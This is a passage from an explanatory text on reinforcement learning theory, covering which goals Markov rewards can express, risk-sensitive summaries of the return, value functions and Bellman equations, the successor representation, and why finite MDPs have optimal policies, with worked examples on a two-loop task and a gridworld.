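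This conflict does not show that the goal is at fault. A taxi company with a limit on its average energy use has an aim that makes sense, and it may reasonably prefer to give up the axiom rather than the goal.

A Markov reward can express other goals if the state includes more information. Suppose we measure success by taking the lower of the two villages' totals in each run and averaging it over runs. This goal satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth, because the value of the next delivery depends on earlier ones. A Markov reward can express it if the state includes both running totals and the current discount weight.

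The same distinction applies to risk. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent should prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble has a mean of 5.5. Averaging square roots gives this preference, since √5 is 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. But a Markov reward for gaining a further 4 must be the same whether the agent already has nothing or 12, while the square root of the total rises by 2 in the first case and by 0.54 in the second.

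Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can avoid this when γ is at least 0.5. If two rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so it cannot be the other's square root or logarithm. They acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible past. They argue that using this exception takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would not work elsewhere. This objection is weaker against adding a running total to the state, which an agent can do in any environment, although doing so greatly increases the number of states.

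A penalty on variance is harder to accommodate. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is three times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1. The better policy has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend adding the missing information to the state.

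That diagnosis seems incomplete, because a variance penalty also violates independence. With the same penalty, a certain return of 1 scores higher than an even chance of 1 or 2. Mixing each option half and half with a certain return of 2 changes the scores to 0.75 and 1.19, which reverses the order. A richer state lets the agent follow the better policy, but no utility function, when averaged, can reproduce the whole ranking.

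Skalse and Abate's last class consists of modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as the instruction to always be able to return to its starting point. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can produce the right ranking, for instance by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But no single reward produces the right ranking in all environments, unless the instruction makes no real difference to the ranking.

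This result depends on requiring one reward to work in every environment. In the standard theory, a reward is defined for a particular MDP, so the difficulty affects designers who don't know the environment in advance. Such designers are common, and Skalse and Abate argue that the difficulty matters in practice, because an agent that trains in an imperfect simulator may be safer if it avoids states from which it could easily reach danger, as well as the dangerous states themselves.

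In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw a moderate conclusion from this debate. They advise researchers to know what the axioms exclude and to be open to other ways of describing goals, but don't ask them to abandon rewards. They emphasize the completeness axiom, because a scalar reward requires a common measure and happiness and justice may not have one. They do want researchers to abandon two other habits, which are focusing on environments at the expense of agents and treating learning as something that ends with a solution. The theorems, including the five-axiom theorem that Abel also worked on, support the advice about rewards, but they don't show how often a designer's goal falls outside the axioms.

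### Other summaries of the return

Even when no reward expresses a goal, there may be an efficient way to pursue it. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for some tasks in each of their classes. The mean is especially easy to work with because the recursion for the return carries over to it, in the form of the Bellman equations. Dynamic programming uses these equations to work backwards from the end of a task, choosing the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow.

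*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies which other summaries of the return this method can optimise exactly in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps. Such a summary must meet two conditions. The first is a form of independence, because the best action in one state must not depend on what would happen in another. The second is that adding the same constant to two returns must not reverse their order, because the best action must not depend on the reward already collected. The only continuous summaries that meet both conditions are the mean, the exponential utilities, and summaries that rank returns in the same way as one of these.

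An exponential utility has the form

U = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]

where log is the natural logarithm. A negative λ makes the agent avoid risk, a positive one makes it seek risk, and U approaches the mean as λ approaches 0. The recursion survives because exp(λ(r + G)) is exp(λr) times exp(λG), so a reward already received changes every option by the same factor. For an undiscounted version of the two-loop task with a fixed number of loops, the utility of the gamble is 0.675 per loop when λ = −1 and 1.132 when λ = −0.5. The left loop is worth 1 in both cases, so the more cautious agent goes left and the less cautious one goes right.

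With discounting, the formula multiplies the return from the next state by γ, so the agent has to replace λ with γλ there, then with γ²λ one step later, and so on. It becomes less averse to risk as time passes and needs to know the time step to choose its actions. Marthe and colleagues note that dynamic programming still works with this adjustment, but the optimal policy is no longer stationary.

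Evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can compute the variance of a given policy's return exactly if it also tracks the mean. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. To optimise it for the total return, dynamic programming needs the reward collected so far as part of the state, and Marthe and colleagues say the resulting algorithms need much more computation.

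A different approach is to apply the risk measure afresh at every step. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study a family of measures that includes CVaR and exponential utility. For a random amount X and a utility function u, the optimized certainty equivalent is the highest value of

η + E[u(X − η)]

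over all numbers η. We can think of η as an amount that the agent takes for certain, with u giving the worth of the remainder. If u(x) = x, the result is the mean. In the recursive version, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus γ times the certainty equivalent of the next state's value. The Bellman equations keep their form, and some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal.

Applying CVaR at every step can favour a different policy from applying it to the total return. Suppose the right action in the two-loop gamble leads at random to a state that pays 4 or to one that pays 0, and only the worst half of outcomes counts. When CVaR is applied at every step, only the state that pays 0 counts, so "always right" has a value of 0 and left is better. When it is applied to the total, good and bad payments within a run partly cancel, and the worst half of the returns has a mean of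 at least 6.4, which is more than the 5.263 from "always left". Mortensen and Talebi regard the choice between the two as a modelling decision. Applying CVaR at every step can be too cautious, while applying it to the total may let an agent enter high-risk states and can lead it to abandon its plans.

They also show that an agent can learn such an objective from samples with guaranteed accuracy exactly when u is finite everywhere. The worst-case criterion fails this condition because it corresponds to a u that is minus infinity for every loss. The worst case can depend on an outcome too rare to appear in any given number of samples.

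Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of choosing a summary in advance. The recursion applies to distributions too, but the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so programs have to approximate. A common method stores N equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In their test on a chain of 70 states with random rewards, the bound was about twice the true error.

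Knowing the distribution of the return does not increase the number of summaries that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. According to Marthe and colleagues, its benefits are practical, such as more stable learning and better exploration. Ties between optimal policies can also prevent the estimated distribution from settling. If a certain return of 2 and an even gamble on 4 or 0 are both optimal, an agent may keep switching between them, and the estimate will switch too. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this by penalising departures from a reference policy and gradually weakening the penalty, which leads the agent to one particular optimal policy. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, the agent ends up taking all the optimal actions equally often. Estimates of the mean can settle without such a penalty, because every optimal policy has the same expected return.

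## The value function: expected return from each state

The expected return depends on where the agent starts. In the two-loop task, an agent that starts at R gets its first 2 immediately, while one that starts at the top and goes right has to wait a step for it. The state-value function gives the expected return from each state s when the agent follows policy π:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The subscript on E means that the agent chooses its actions according to π. The action-value function also fixes the first action:

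q_π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Here the agent takes action a in state s, even if π would never choose it there, and follows π from the next step on. People often call q the Q-function, after Watkins's Q-learning, but the idea is older. Sutton and Barto trace it to Claude Shannon, who suggested in 1950 that a chess program could use a function of a position and a move to decide whether the move was worth exploring.

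These are the values in the two-loop task for γ = 0.9:

| | Always left | Fair coin at the top | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of top | 5.263 | 7.368 | 9.474 |
| Value of L | 4.737 | 6.632 | 8.526 |
| Value of R | 6.737 | 8.632 | 10.526 |
| Value of going left at the top | 5.263 | 6.968 | 8.674 |
| Value of going right at the top | 6.063 | 7.768 | 9.474 |

The environment and rewards are the same in every column, but every value changes with the policy. The value of L is therefore defined only once we specify what the agent will do afterwards. Under the "always left" policy, the agent never reaches R from the top, but R still has a value, which is the return the agent would get if it started there. Going right is worth only 6.063 in the first column because the agent does it once, collects the 2 and then goes left forever.

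A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. For the fair coin, this is 0.5 × 6.968 + 0.5 × 7.768 = 7.368.

### Reward, return, value and optimal value

A state's value can differ from its reward. L gives a reward of 0 under every policy, but its value under "always left" is 4.737 because the agent goes from there to the top, where it receives a reward of 1.

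Value also differs from the return. If the right loop gives a reward of 4 or 0 at random, the return for "always right" varies from run to run, but the value of the top state stays at 9.474.

The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves there. Sutton and Barto use golf to show how it can differ from the state's value under a particular policy. Each stroke has a reward of −1 and there is no discount, so a position's value is minus the expected number of strokes to the hole. For a player who uses only a putter, the tee has a value of −6, and a sand trap has a value of minus infinity because the putter can't get the ball out. If the player may also use a driver, the best plan from the tee is two drives and a putt, so the tee's optimal value is −3.

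Without rewards there would be no values. Sutton and Barto nevertheless consider value estimation arguably the most important idea from six decades of work on reinforcement learning, because agents use values to make decisions and values are much harder to determine than rewards. They acknowledge that value estimates aren't always necessary. Evolutionary methods, for example, try out whole policies, keep those that earn the most reward and vary them at random. But these methods ignore which states a policy visited and which actions it took there, so they usually waste information.

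### The Bellman equation

To compute a value directly from its definition, we would have to average over every possible future. The recursion for the return, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, gives a shorter way. Taking the expectation of both sides from state s gives

v_π(s) = E_π[Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s]

The policy gives the probability of each action, and p gives the probability of each next state and reward. Once the agent is in the next state s', its expected return from there is v_π(s'). Therefore

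v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_(s', r) p(s', r | s, a) (r + γv_π(s'))

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over pairs of next state and reward. This is the Bellman equation for v_π. In words, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The Bellman optimality equation, which we come to later, takes the best action instead of averaging over the policy's choices.

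Replacing the expected return with v_π(s') requires two assumptions. The Markov property ensures that the route to s' does not affect what the environment does next, and a stationary policy ensures that it does not affect what the agent does next. An agent that alternates between left and right violates the second assumption. Its expected return from the top is 7.147 if it goes left next and 7.589 if it goes right, so the location alone does not determine the value.

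There is one Bellman equation for each state. For "always left" with γ = 0.9, they are:

v(top) = 1 + 0.9 v(L)

v(L) = 0 + 0.9 v(top)

v(R) = 2 + 0.9 v(top)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(top) = 1 + 0.81 v(top), so v(top) = 1/0.19 = 5.263. Then v(L) = 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737 and v(R) = 2 + 4.737 = 6.737.

We can also solve the equations by repeated substitution. We start with a guess of 0 for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand sides and use the results as new guesses. The guesses for (top, L, R) are (1, 0, 2) after one round, (1, 0.9, 2.9) after two and (1.81, 0.9, 2.9) after three. After k rounds, each guess is the expected discounted reward from the next k steps, so the guesses approach the true values as k grows. Sutton and Barto call this method iterative policy evaluation.

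Both methods require us to know p. An agent that doesn't know p can estimate the value of each state by following the policy many times and averaging the returns it gets from that state. This can be slow if the returns vary a lot. In the version of the right loop that pays 4 or 0, the return has a standard deviation of 3.07, so the average of 100 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.31.

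### Why there is only one solution

With many states, it is easier to write the equations in matrix form. Once we fix a policy, each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state, which Farahmand describes as the transition probabilities that the policy induces. Let P be the table of these probabilities, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let r be the list of expected rewards under the policy and v the list of values. For "always left", with the states in the order top, L, R, the rows of P are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and r is (1, 0, 2). The Bellman equations become

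v = r + γPv

and moving γPv to the left gives (I − γP)v = r, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. If I − γP has an inverse, then

v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, give a short proof that the inverse of I − γP exists when γ is below 1. Take any list of numbers x that are not all zero, and let m be their largest absolute value. Each row of P adds up to 1, so each entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, and each entry of γPx is at most γm in absolute value. Subtracting γPx from x therefore leaves at least one entry with absolute value (1 − γ)m or more, which is not zero. Since I − γP is square and never turns a non-zero list into all zeros, it has an inverse.

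Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, reaches the same conclusion without matrices. Suppose two sets of values both satisfy the Bellman equations, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. The rewards cancel, so the difference in each state is γ times an average of the differences in the next states. So d is at most γd, which is possible only if d is 0.

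Both proofs fail when γ is 1, and the equations can then have no solution or infinitely many. In the two-loop task, the equations for "always left" become v(top) = 1 + v(L) and v(L) = v(top), which contradict each other. Flemming describes a corridor of three cells in which the agent gets 1 for reaching the third cell, where the episode ends, and 0 otherwise. If the agent keeps moving back and forth between the first two cells, the equations are v(1) = v(2) and v(2) = v(1). They hold whenever the two values are equal, although the true values are both 0 because the agent never gets a reward. With γ = 0.9, the equations become v(1) = 0.9 v(2) and v(2) = 0.9 v(1), and the only solution is 0 for both cells.

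Sutton and Barto therefore require that either γ is below 1 or the policy is sure to end the episode from every state.

### Value as a count of visits

The matrix formula also gives a second way to understand value. The geometric series for 1/(1 − γ) has a matrix counterpart:

(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entries of P² are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly two steps, those of P³ in three steps, and so on. Adding the powers of P, with Pᵏ weighted by γᵏ, gives the expected number of visits to each state, where a visit k steps from now counts as γᵏ and being in the current state now counts as one visit.

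These are the discounted visits for "always right" with γ = 0.9:

| Starting state | Visits to top | Visits to L | Visits to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | 5.263 | 0 | 4.737 |
| L | 4.737 | 1 | 4.263 |
| R | 4.737 | 0 | 5.263 |

Starting from the top, the agent is there at steps 0, 2, 4, …, which gives 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 5.263 discounted visits. It is at R at steps 1, 3, 5, …, which gives γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = 4.737. Each visit to R yields 2 and each visit to the top yields 0, so the value of the top is 4.737 × 2 = 9.474. Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

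Peter Dayan introduced this table to reinforcement learning in 1993 as the successor representation. Gershman, Moore and colleagues write in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that its purpose was to help an agent generalise between states that lead to similar places. L and R both lead straight to the top, so their rows are the same except for the first visit.

The table separates the effects of visits and rewards on value. The visits depend on the environment's transitions and the policy, while the rewards come from the task. If the reward at R drops from 2 to 1.5, the visits stay the same and the value of the top becomes 4.737 × 1.5 = 7.105. If the reward stays at 2 but the way back from R takes an extra step with no reward, the visits to R fall to 3.321 and the value of the top falls to 6.642. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how the brain might learn about several types of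 reward, notes that an agent with a stored table can recompute its values immediately when the rewards change.

This separation is not quite complete if we count only states, because the expected reward in a state can depend on which action the policy takes. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* therefore averages each state's reward over the policy's actions. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) instead counts state-action pairs, so the policy affects only the counts. For the fair coin, starting at the top, the discounted counts are 2.632 for left, 2.632 for right, and 2.368 for the way back from each of L and R. Only left and the way back from R give a reward, 1 and 2 respectively, so the value is 2.632 × 1 + 2.368 × 2 = 7.368.

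Definitions of the table vary. Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ so that each row adds up to 1. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, the scaled entries are the probabilities that it stops in each state. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) starts counting from the next state, which changes the number of visits from top to R from 4.737 to 5.263. To get the right value from that table, we multiply by γ and add the current reward. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses undiscounted visits for tasks that end.

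### One table for every reward

An agent could learn the visit table before it has a task, and use it later for whatever rewards it receives. But the table applies to only one policy. If the reward at R drops to 1, the table above correctly gives "always right" a value of 4.737 from the top, but we can't use it to find out that "always left" is now better, at 5.263.

Forward-backward representation learning tries to solve this problem by learning many policies and their visits together, without any rewards. Given a reward, it then selects a matching policy. A full table has one row and one column for every state-action pair, so the method compresses the tables into lists of d numbers. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that in a finite environment, d must be at least the number of state-action pairs to represent the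 visits exactly. The two-loop task needs only 4 numbers, but no finite d is enough when states are continuous.

For a single policy, this follows because the visit table has an inverse, so it turns every non-zero list of rewards into non-zero values. A table compressed to fewer dimensions must turn some non-zero rewards into values of 0 everywhere, and multiplying those rewards by a large number makes the error as large as we like. Zheng and colleagues prove that compression can also cause arbitrarily large errors in the optimal action values. So one compressed representation can't give accurate values for all rewards, but the rewards people want to use may not cause large errors.

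Zheng and colleagues also identify a circular dependency between the policies and the learned visits. Their alternative learns visits only for the policy that collected the data. When given a reward, it computes that policy's action values and improves on the policy once. In small tests, this version converged with errors about 100,000 times smaller than the original method's. Across ten simulated control tasks, it performed 24 per cent better on average without further training. It is more reliable partly because it makes only one improvement, which is not generally enough to produce an optimal policy.

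### The gridworld under a random policy

Sutton and Barto give a larger example, a grid of 25 cells in which the agent moves north, south, east or west. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is and costs 1. Two cells are special. Any action in cell A yields 10 and takes the agent to A', four cells below. Any action in cell B yields 5 and takes it to B', two cells below. All other moves yield 0. The agent chooses each direction with probability 1/4, and γ is 0.9. The values, to one decimal place, are:

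| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.3 | 8.8 (A) | 4.4 | 5.3 (B) | 1.5 |
| Row 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (B') | −0.4 |
| Row 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Row 5 | −1.9 | −1.3 (A') | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The top left corner shows how far reward and value can differ. Half of the moves from there hit a wall, so the expected next reward is −0.5, the lowest on the grid. But the corner has a value of 3.3, because a quarter of the moves lead to A.

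The agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving A, but A's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands on A', which has a value of −1.3. The Bellman equation gives 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) = 8.83. A' has a negative value because it is on the bottom edge. A quarter of the moves from there hit the wall, so the expected immediate reward is −0.25, and the agent is likely to hit the edge again before it gets back to A or B. Its next position is A' or one of the three neighbouring cells, and these four cells have an average value of −1.2. The value of A' is therefore −0.25 + 0.9 × (−1.2) = −1.33.

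B gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3 because B' has a positive value. B' is not on an edge, so the next move carries no penalty, and the four neighbours of B' have values of 1.9, −0.6, 0.7 and −0.4. Their average is 0.4, so the value of B' is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the value of B is 5 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 5.32. The value of B' is positive because the chance of reaching A or B again outweighs the risk of hitting the walls.

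The value of A is less than its reward only because the agent moves at random afterwards. If the agent instead walked straight back up from A' each time, it would collect 10 every five steps, and the value of A would be 10/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 24.4, the highest any policy can achieve there.

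## The optimal policy: best from every state at once

An agent in the gridworld can raise the value of A from 8.8 to 24.4 by walking straight back to it instead of moving at random. It can surely do better than random moves from the other 24 cells too. But an optimal policy must be best from all 25 cells at once, and it isn't obvious that such a policy exists.

Sutton and Barto compare policies state by state. A policy π is at least as good as a policy π' if

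v_π(s) ≥ v_π'(s) for every state s

and π is optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy.

### Policies with no ranking

In the two-loop task with γ = 0.9, "always right" has a higher value than the fair coin in all three states, and the fair coin has a higher value than "always left" in all three. Any two stationary policies can be ranked in this task because the agent chooses only at the top, and the values of L and R increase with the value of the top.

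When there is a choice of action in each of two states, some pairs of policies can't be ranked. Suppose an episode starts in state X or state Y and ends after one action. In X, action a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. In Y, the rewards are reversed. The policy that always takes a then has a higher value from X than the policy that always takes b, but a lower value from Y.

| Policy | Value of X | Value of Y |
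|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | 0 |
| always b | 0 | 1 |
| a in X, b in Y | 1 | 1 |
| b in X, a in Y | 0 | 0 |

"Always a" is better from X and "always b" is better from Y, so neither is at least as good as the other. Sutton and Barto therefore call the ordering partial. (Strictly speaking it is a preorder, because two different policies can have the same value in every state.)

A partial ordering doesn't always have a best element. If "always a" and "always b" were the only policies, neither would be optimal, although no policy would be better than either. This task has an optimal policy because the agent can choose separately in each state. If we plot each policy with the value of X on one axis and the value of Y on the other, the points fill a square, and the optimal policy is at the corner (1, 1). The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* call it somewhat surprising that the value functions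 of every finite MDP have such a corner.

It is surprising that one policy can be best from every state, because the states usually affect one another. Farahmand points out that, until this is proved, the best policy from some states might not be the best from others. Two features of an MDP prevent this. By the Markov property, the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so different starting points never require different behaviour in the same state. And each state's value enters the Bellman equations of other states with a weight of zero or more, so raising one state's value can't lower another's.

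### Why a finite MDP has an optimal policy

These two features make the result plausible but don't prove it. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. It finds a list of values, finds a policy that has those values, and shows that no policy has higher ones.

Take any list of values v, with one number for each state. The optimality operator T replaces each number with the best result of looking one step ahead:

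(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v(s')]

Let the distance between two lists be their largest difference in any state. Applying T to both lists multiplies this distance by at most γ. The factor of γ comes from the averaging and the discount, as in the earlier proof that the Bellman equations have only one solution. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the new operation, taking the best action, cannot increase the distance. Suppose the best action is worth 7 under one list and the best action under the other is worth 5. The action worth 7 under the first list is worth at most 5 under the second, so its two values already differed by at least 2.

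For the two-loop task with γ = 0.9 and the states ordered top, L, R, we can start from the lists (0, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 10). Applying T once gives (1, 0, 2) and (10, 9, 11), and applying it again gives (1.8, 0.9, 2.9) and (9.9, 9, 11). The distance between the two lists falls from 10 to 9 and then to 8.1.

Now apply T repeatedly to a single list. Each change is at most γ times the change before it, so the list settles down to a limit, and T leaves that limit unchanged. Such a list is a fixed point of T. There can't be two of them, because T would leave the distance between them unchanged instead of shrinking it. Let w be the single fixed point. In the two-loop task it is (9.474, 8.526, 10.526). (Repeating T is also a practical way to compute w, which we come to later.)

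The equation w = Tw is the Bellman optimality equation:

w(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) w(s')]

Because there are finitely many actions, at least one attains this maximum in each state. A policy that always chooses such an action is called greedy with respect to w. For this policy, the optimality equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, whose only solution is the policy's value function, so w is that value function.

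We still have to show that no other policy does better, even one that remembers everything that has happened. Let an agent follow any policy for n steps, then receive a final reward of w(Sₙ) in place of all later rewards. For its last action, the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected final reward depends only on the state Sₙ₋₁ and the action, by the Markov property. By the optimality equation, this sum is at most w(Sₙ₋₁). The agent would therefore do at least as well on average by stopping one step earlier with a final reward of w(Sₙ₋₁). Repeating the argument back to the start shows that the expected return with the final reward is at most w(s) from a starting state s. Replacing the later rewards with the final reward changes the expected return by at most γⁿ times a constant, which goes to zero as n grows. So no policy has an expected return above w(s).

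The agent that alternates between left and right shows how a policy with memory can earn less than the optimal policy. Going left the first time at the top and right every time after that gives an expected return of 8.674, which is 0.8 less than always going right. If the alternating agent goes left first, it loses this 0.8 at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, for a discounted total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.3263. Its expected return is 9.4737 − 2.3263 = 7.1474, which matches the figure we found earlier.

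Every finite MDP with γ below 1 therefore has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy, and w is the optimal state-value function v*. In *CSE 542*, Jamieson finds it surprising that a policy that depends only on the current state can match every policy that uses the time step, randomness or history.

Many policies can be optimal, even though v* is unique. The gridworld has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At least 16 are optimal, because all four actions have the same effect in A and also in B. In the two-loop task with γ = 0.5, both loops have the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the alternating one.

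Szepesvári proves the theorem in a different order. He begins with v*(s), the least upper bound on the values of all policies from s, and shows that it satisfies the optimality equation. For each state, some policy has a value from that state as close to v* as we like. An agent can take the best first action and then switch to the policy for the state it lands in. This combined policy has to remember where the first step led. Once he has shown that v* satisfies the equation, a greedy policy achieves the same values without memory.

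### Flemming's repairs

Sutton and Barto state that an optimal policy always exists, but they don't prove it. Flemming points out that they derive the optimality equation from the claim that an optimal policy takes only the actions with the highest values, which depends on the policy improvement theorem from their next chapter. By this theorem, acting greedily on a policy's own action values never makes the policy worse. Their proof of it is a sketch that omits the conditions under which it holds. Flemming supplies these conditions and proves that a policy is optimal exactly when it is greedy with respect to its own action values.

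Flemming's proof that an optimal policy exists also has a gap. It uses Zorn's lemma, a result from set theory, to obtain a policy that no other policy beats. But an unbeaten policy need not be at least as good as every other one, as we saw with "always a" and "always b". Flemming's later theorems can close this gap. Acting greedily on an unbeaten policy can't raise its value in any state, so its values satisfy the optimality equation. Since that equation has only one solution, all unbeaten policies have the same values. Every policy has an unbeaten one that is at least as good, so the unbeaten policies are optimal. This argument covers only stationary policies, while the payment argument above also covers policies with memory.

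### When there is no optimal policy

The theorem can fail when one of its assumptions does not hold. Essentially the same proof works for infinitely many states if the states are countable, the rewards are bounded, each state has finitely many actions and γ is below 1.

If there are infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose there is one state, the actions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n and ends the episode. Every action is then worse than the next one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. The optimal value is still well defined as the least upper bound, which is 1, but no policy achieves it. In practice this failure is mild. Szepesvári calls a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of v* in every state, and here choosing any action with n of at least 1/ε is ε-optimal.

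With γ = 1, an agent can end up with nothing by postponing forever. Suppose the state records the current size of the prize that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, and the agent can either take it or wait. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so the optimal value of every state is 1. Taking the prize always gives less than 1, while waiting leads to another state with an optimal value of 1, so the greedy policy waits forever and gets nothing. With γ = 0.9, as we saw, it is best to take the prize at 3/4.

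Without discounting, a policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal values can be suboptimal, even in a finite task that has an optimal policy. In Flemming's three-cell corridor, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the third cell, always going right is optimal. But a step to the left doesn't reduce the return if the agent goes right afterwards, so every action has an optimal action value of 1. An agent that moves back and forth between the first two cells forever is therefore also greedy, but its return is 0.

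There may also be no optimal policy if the agent can't see the state. Suppose it cannot tell X from Y. It then has to choose a with the same probability p in both, so the value of X is p and the value of Y is 1 − p. This reduces the square of possible values to the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which excludes the corner (1, 1). Moving along the diagonal raises one value and lowers the other, so no policy on it is optimal. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan described this difficulty in 1994 for agents that see only part of the state. Memory often helps such agents, but it can't help here because the episode ends after one action.

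Function approximation can cause the same problem even if the agent sees the state perfectly. A neural network with fewer parameters than there are states may not be able to represent an independent choice of action for each state, so improving the policy in one state may make it worse in another. Naik and colleagues use this in their argument against discounting, which we discuss along with the discount factor.

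### One score from a distribution of starting states

Many methods avoid the partial ordering by giving each policy a single score. Let d(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s. The score is the expected return from a random start:

J(π) = Σ_s d(s) v_π(s)

Any two policies now have a ranking, but the ranking can depend on d. If 70 per cent of episodes start in X, "always a" scores 0.7 and "always b" scores 0.3. If 30 per cent start in X, the scores swap.

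If one policy is at least as good as another in every state, it scores at least as high under J for every distribution d of starting states. The converse holds too, because d can put all the probability on any single state.

An agent that cannot tell X from Y has no policy that is best from both states, but it has at least one that maximises J. If 70 per cent of starts are in X, the score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, so "always a" is best. If X and Y are equally likely starts, every policy scores 0.5. J doesn't help with the actions that give a reward of 1 − 1/n, because for every policy there is another that scores higher.

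In a finite MDP with γ below 1, an agent that sees the state and can choose freely in each one can satisfy both definitions. An optimal policy maximises J for every d, since it has the highest value in every state. A policy that maximises J must have the value v*(s) in every state where d(s) is positive, because a lower value there would reduce J. It must also have the value v*(s) in every state it can reach from those states, because a lower value later would reduce the value at the start. It can do anything in states it never reaches. The two definitions therefore select the same policies if every state has a positive chance of being the start.

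Suppose every run in the gridworld starts at A. Under the best policy, the agent goes from A to A' and straight back up, so it visits only five cells. In the other 20, the policy could have the agent keep walking into a wall or wander aimlessly, and J would still be 24.4. If something then moved the agent to the bottom right corner, a policy that kept hitting the wall there would have a value of −10, while the optimal value of that corner is 11.7. This difference matters when an agent meets states that were absent from its training. A policy can maximize J and still act badly in those states, but the state-by-state definition requires it to do as well as possible from every state.

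Memory doesn't raise the highest achievable J either. *The Fundamental Theorem* shows that for any policy and any d, some stationary policy produces the same discounted number of visits to every state-action pair, and therefore the same expected return. Suppose an agent starts at the top of the two-loop task, goes left once, and then always goes right. With γ = 0.9, it makes 5.263 discounted visits to the top and goes left on 1 of them. An agent without memory that goes left with probability 1/5.263 = 0.19 has the same discounted visit counts and the same expected return, 8.674.

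The match depends on the starting state. Suppose the agent with memory goes left only when the top is its first state. Starting from L, it goes right on every visit to the top, so its return is 8.526. The matching agent without memory gets only 0.9 × 8.674 = 7.806 from L. So a single stationary policy can't always reproduce a policy with memory from every state, although some stationary policy is at least as good from every state.

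### Agents that never stop learning

Under both definitions, a fixed policy can be optimal, and once an agent finds it, the agent has nothing left to learn. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that such a policy is the wrong target for agents that should keep learning, and that the problems worth studying in continual learning are those without a fixed optimal policy.

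They argue partly from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the real world is far richer than anything an agent inside it can represent, so it appears to keep changing unpredictably. They also point out that an agent in the real world can't return to an earlier state and try again, so it can't estimate its expected return by repeating a run from the same start. Most well-known successes of reinforcement learning avoided these problems, including AlphaGo and Bowling's poker program, DeepStack. Their designers trained a policy or value function and then tested it.

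Their objection is convincing as a claim about policies that an agent can find and represent, but it doesn't show that there is no optimal policy. If we count the agent's entire history as the state, their environments become MDPs with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded rewards, so the existence theorem guarantees an optimal policy when γ is below 1. But no state ever occurs twice, and no agent of limited size could store that policy.

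Bowling and Elelimy propose judging an agent by its behaviour instead of by the policy it ends up with. In their model, the probability of the next observation may depend on the whole history. The agent has a learning rule, which uses its experience so far to choose the policy it follows next. A deviation φ is a systematic change to these choices, such as replacing each of them with one fixed policy. The regret for φ over T steps is

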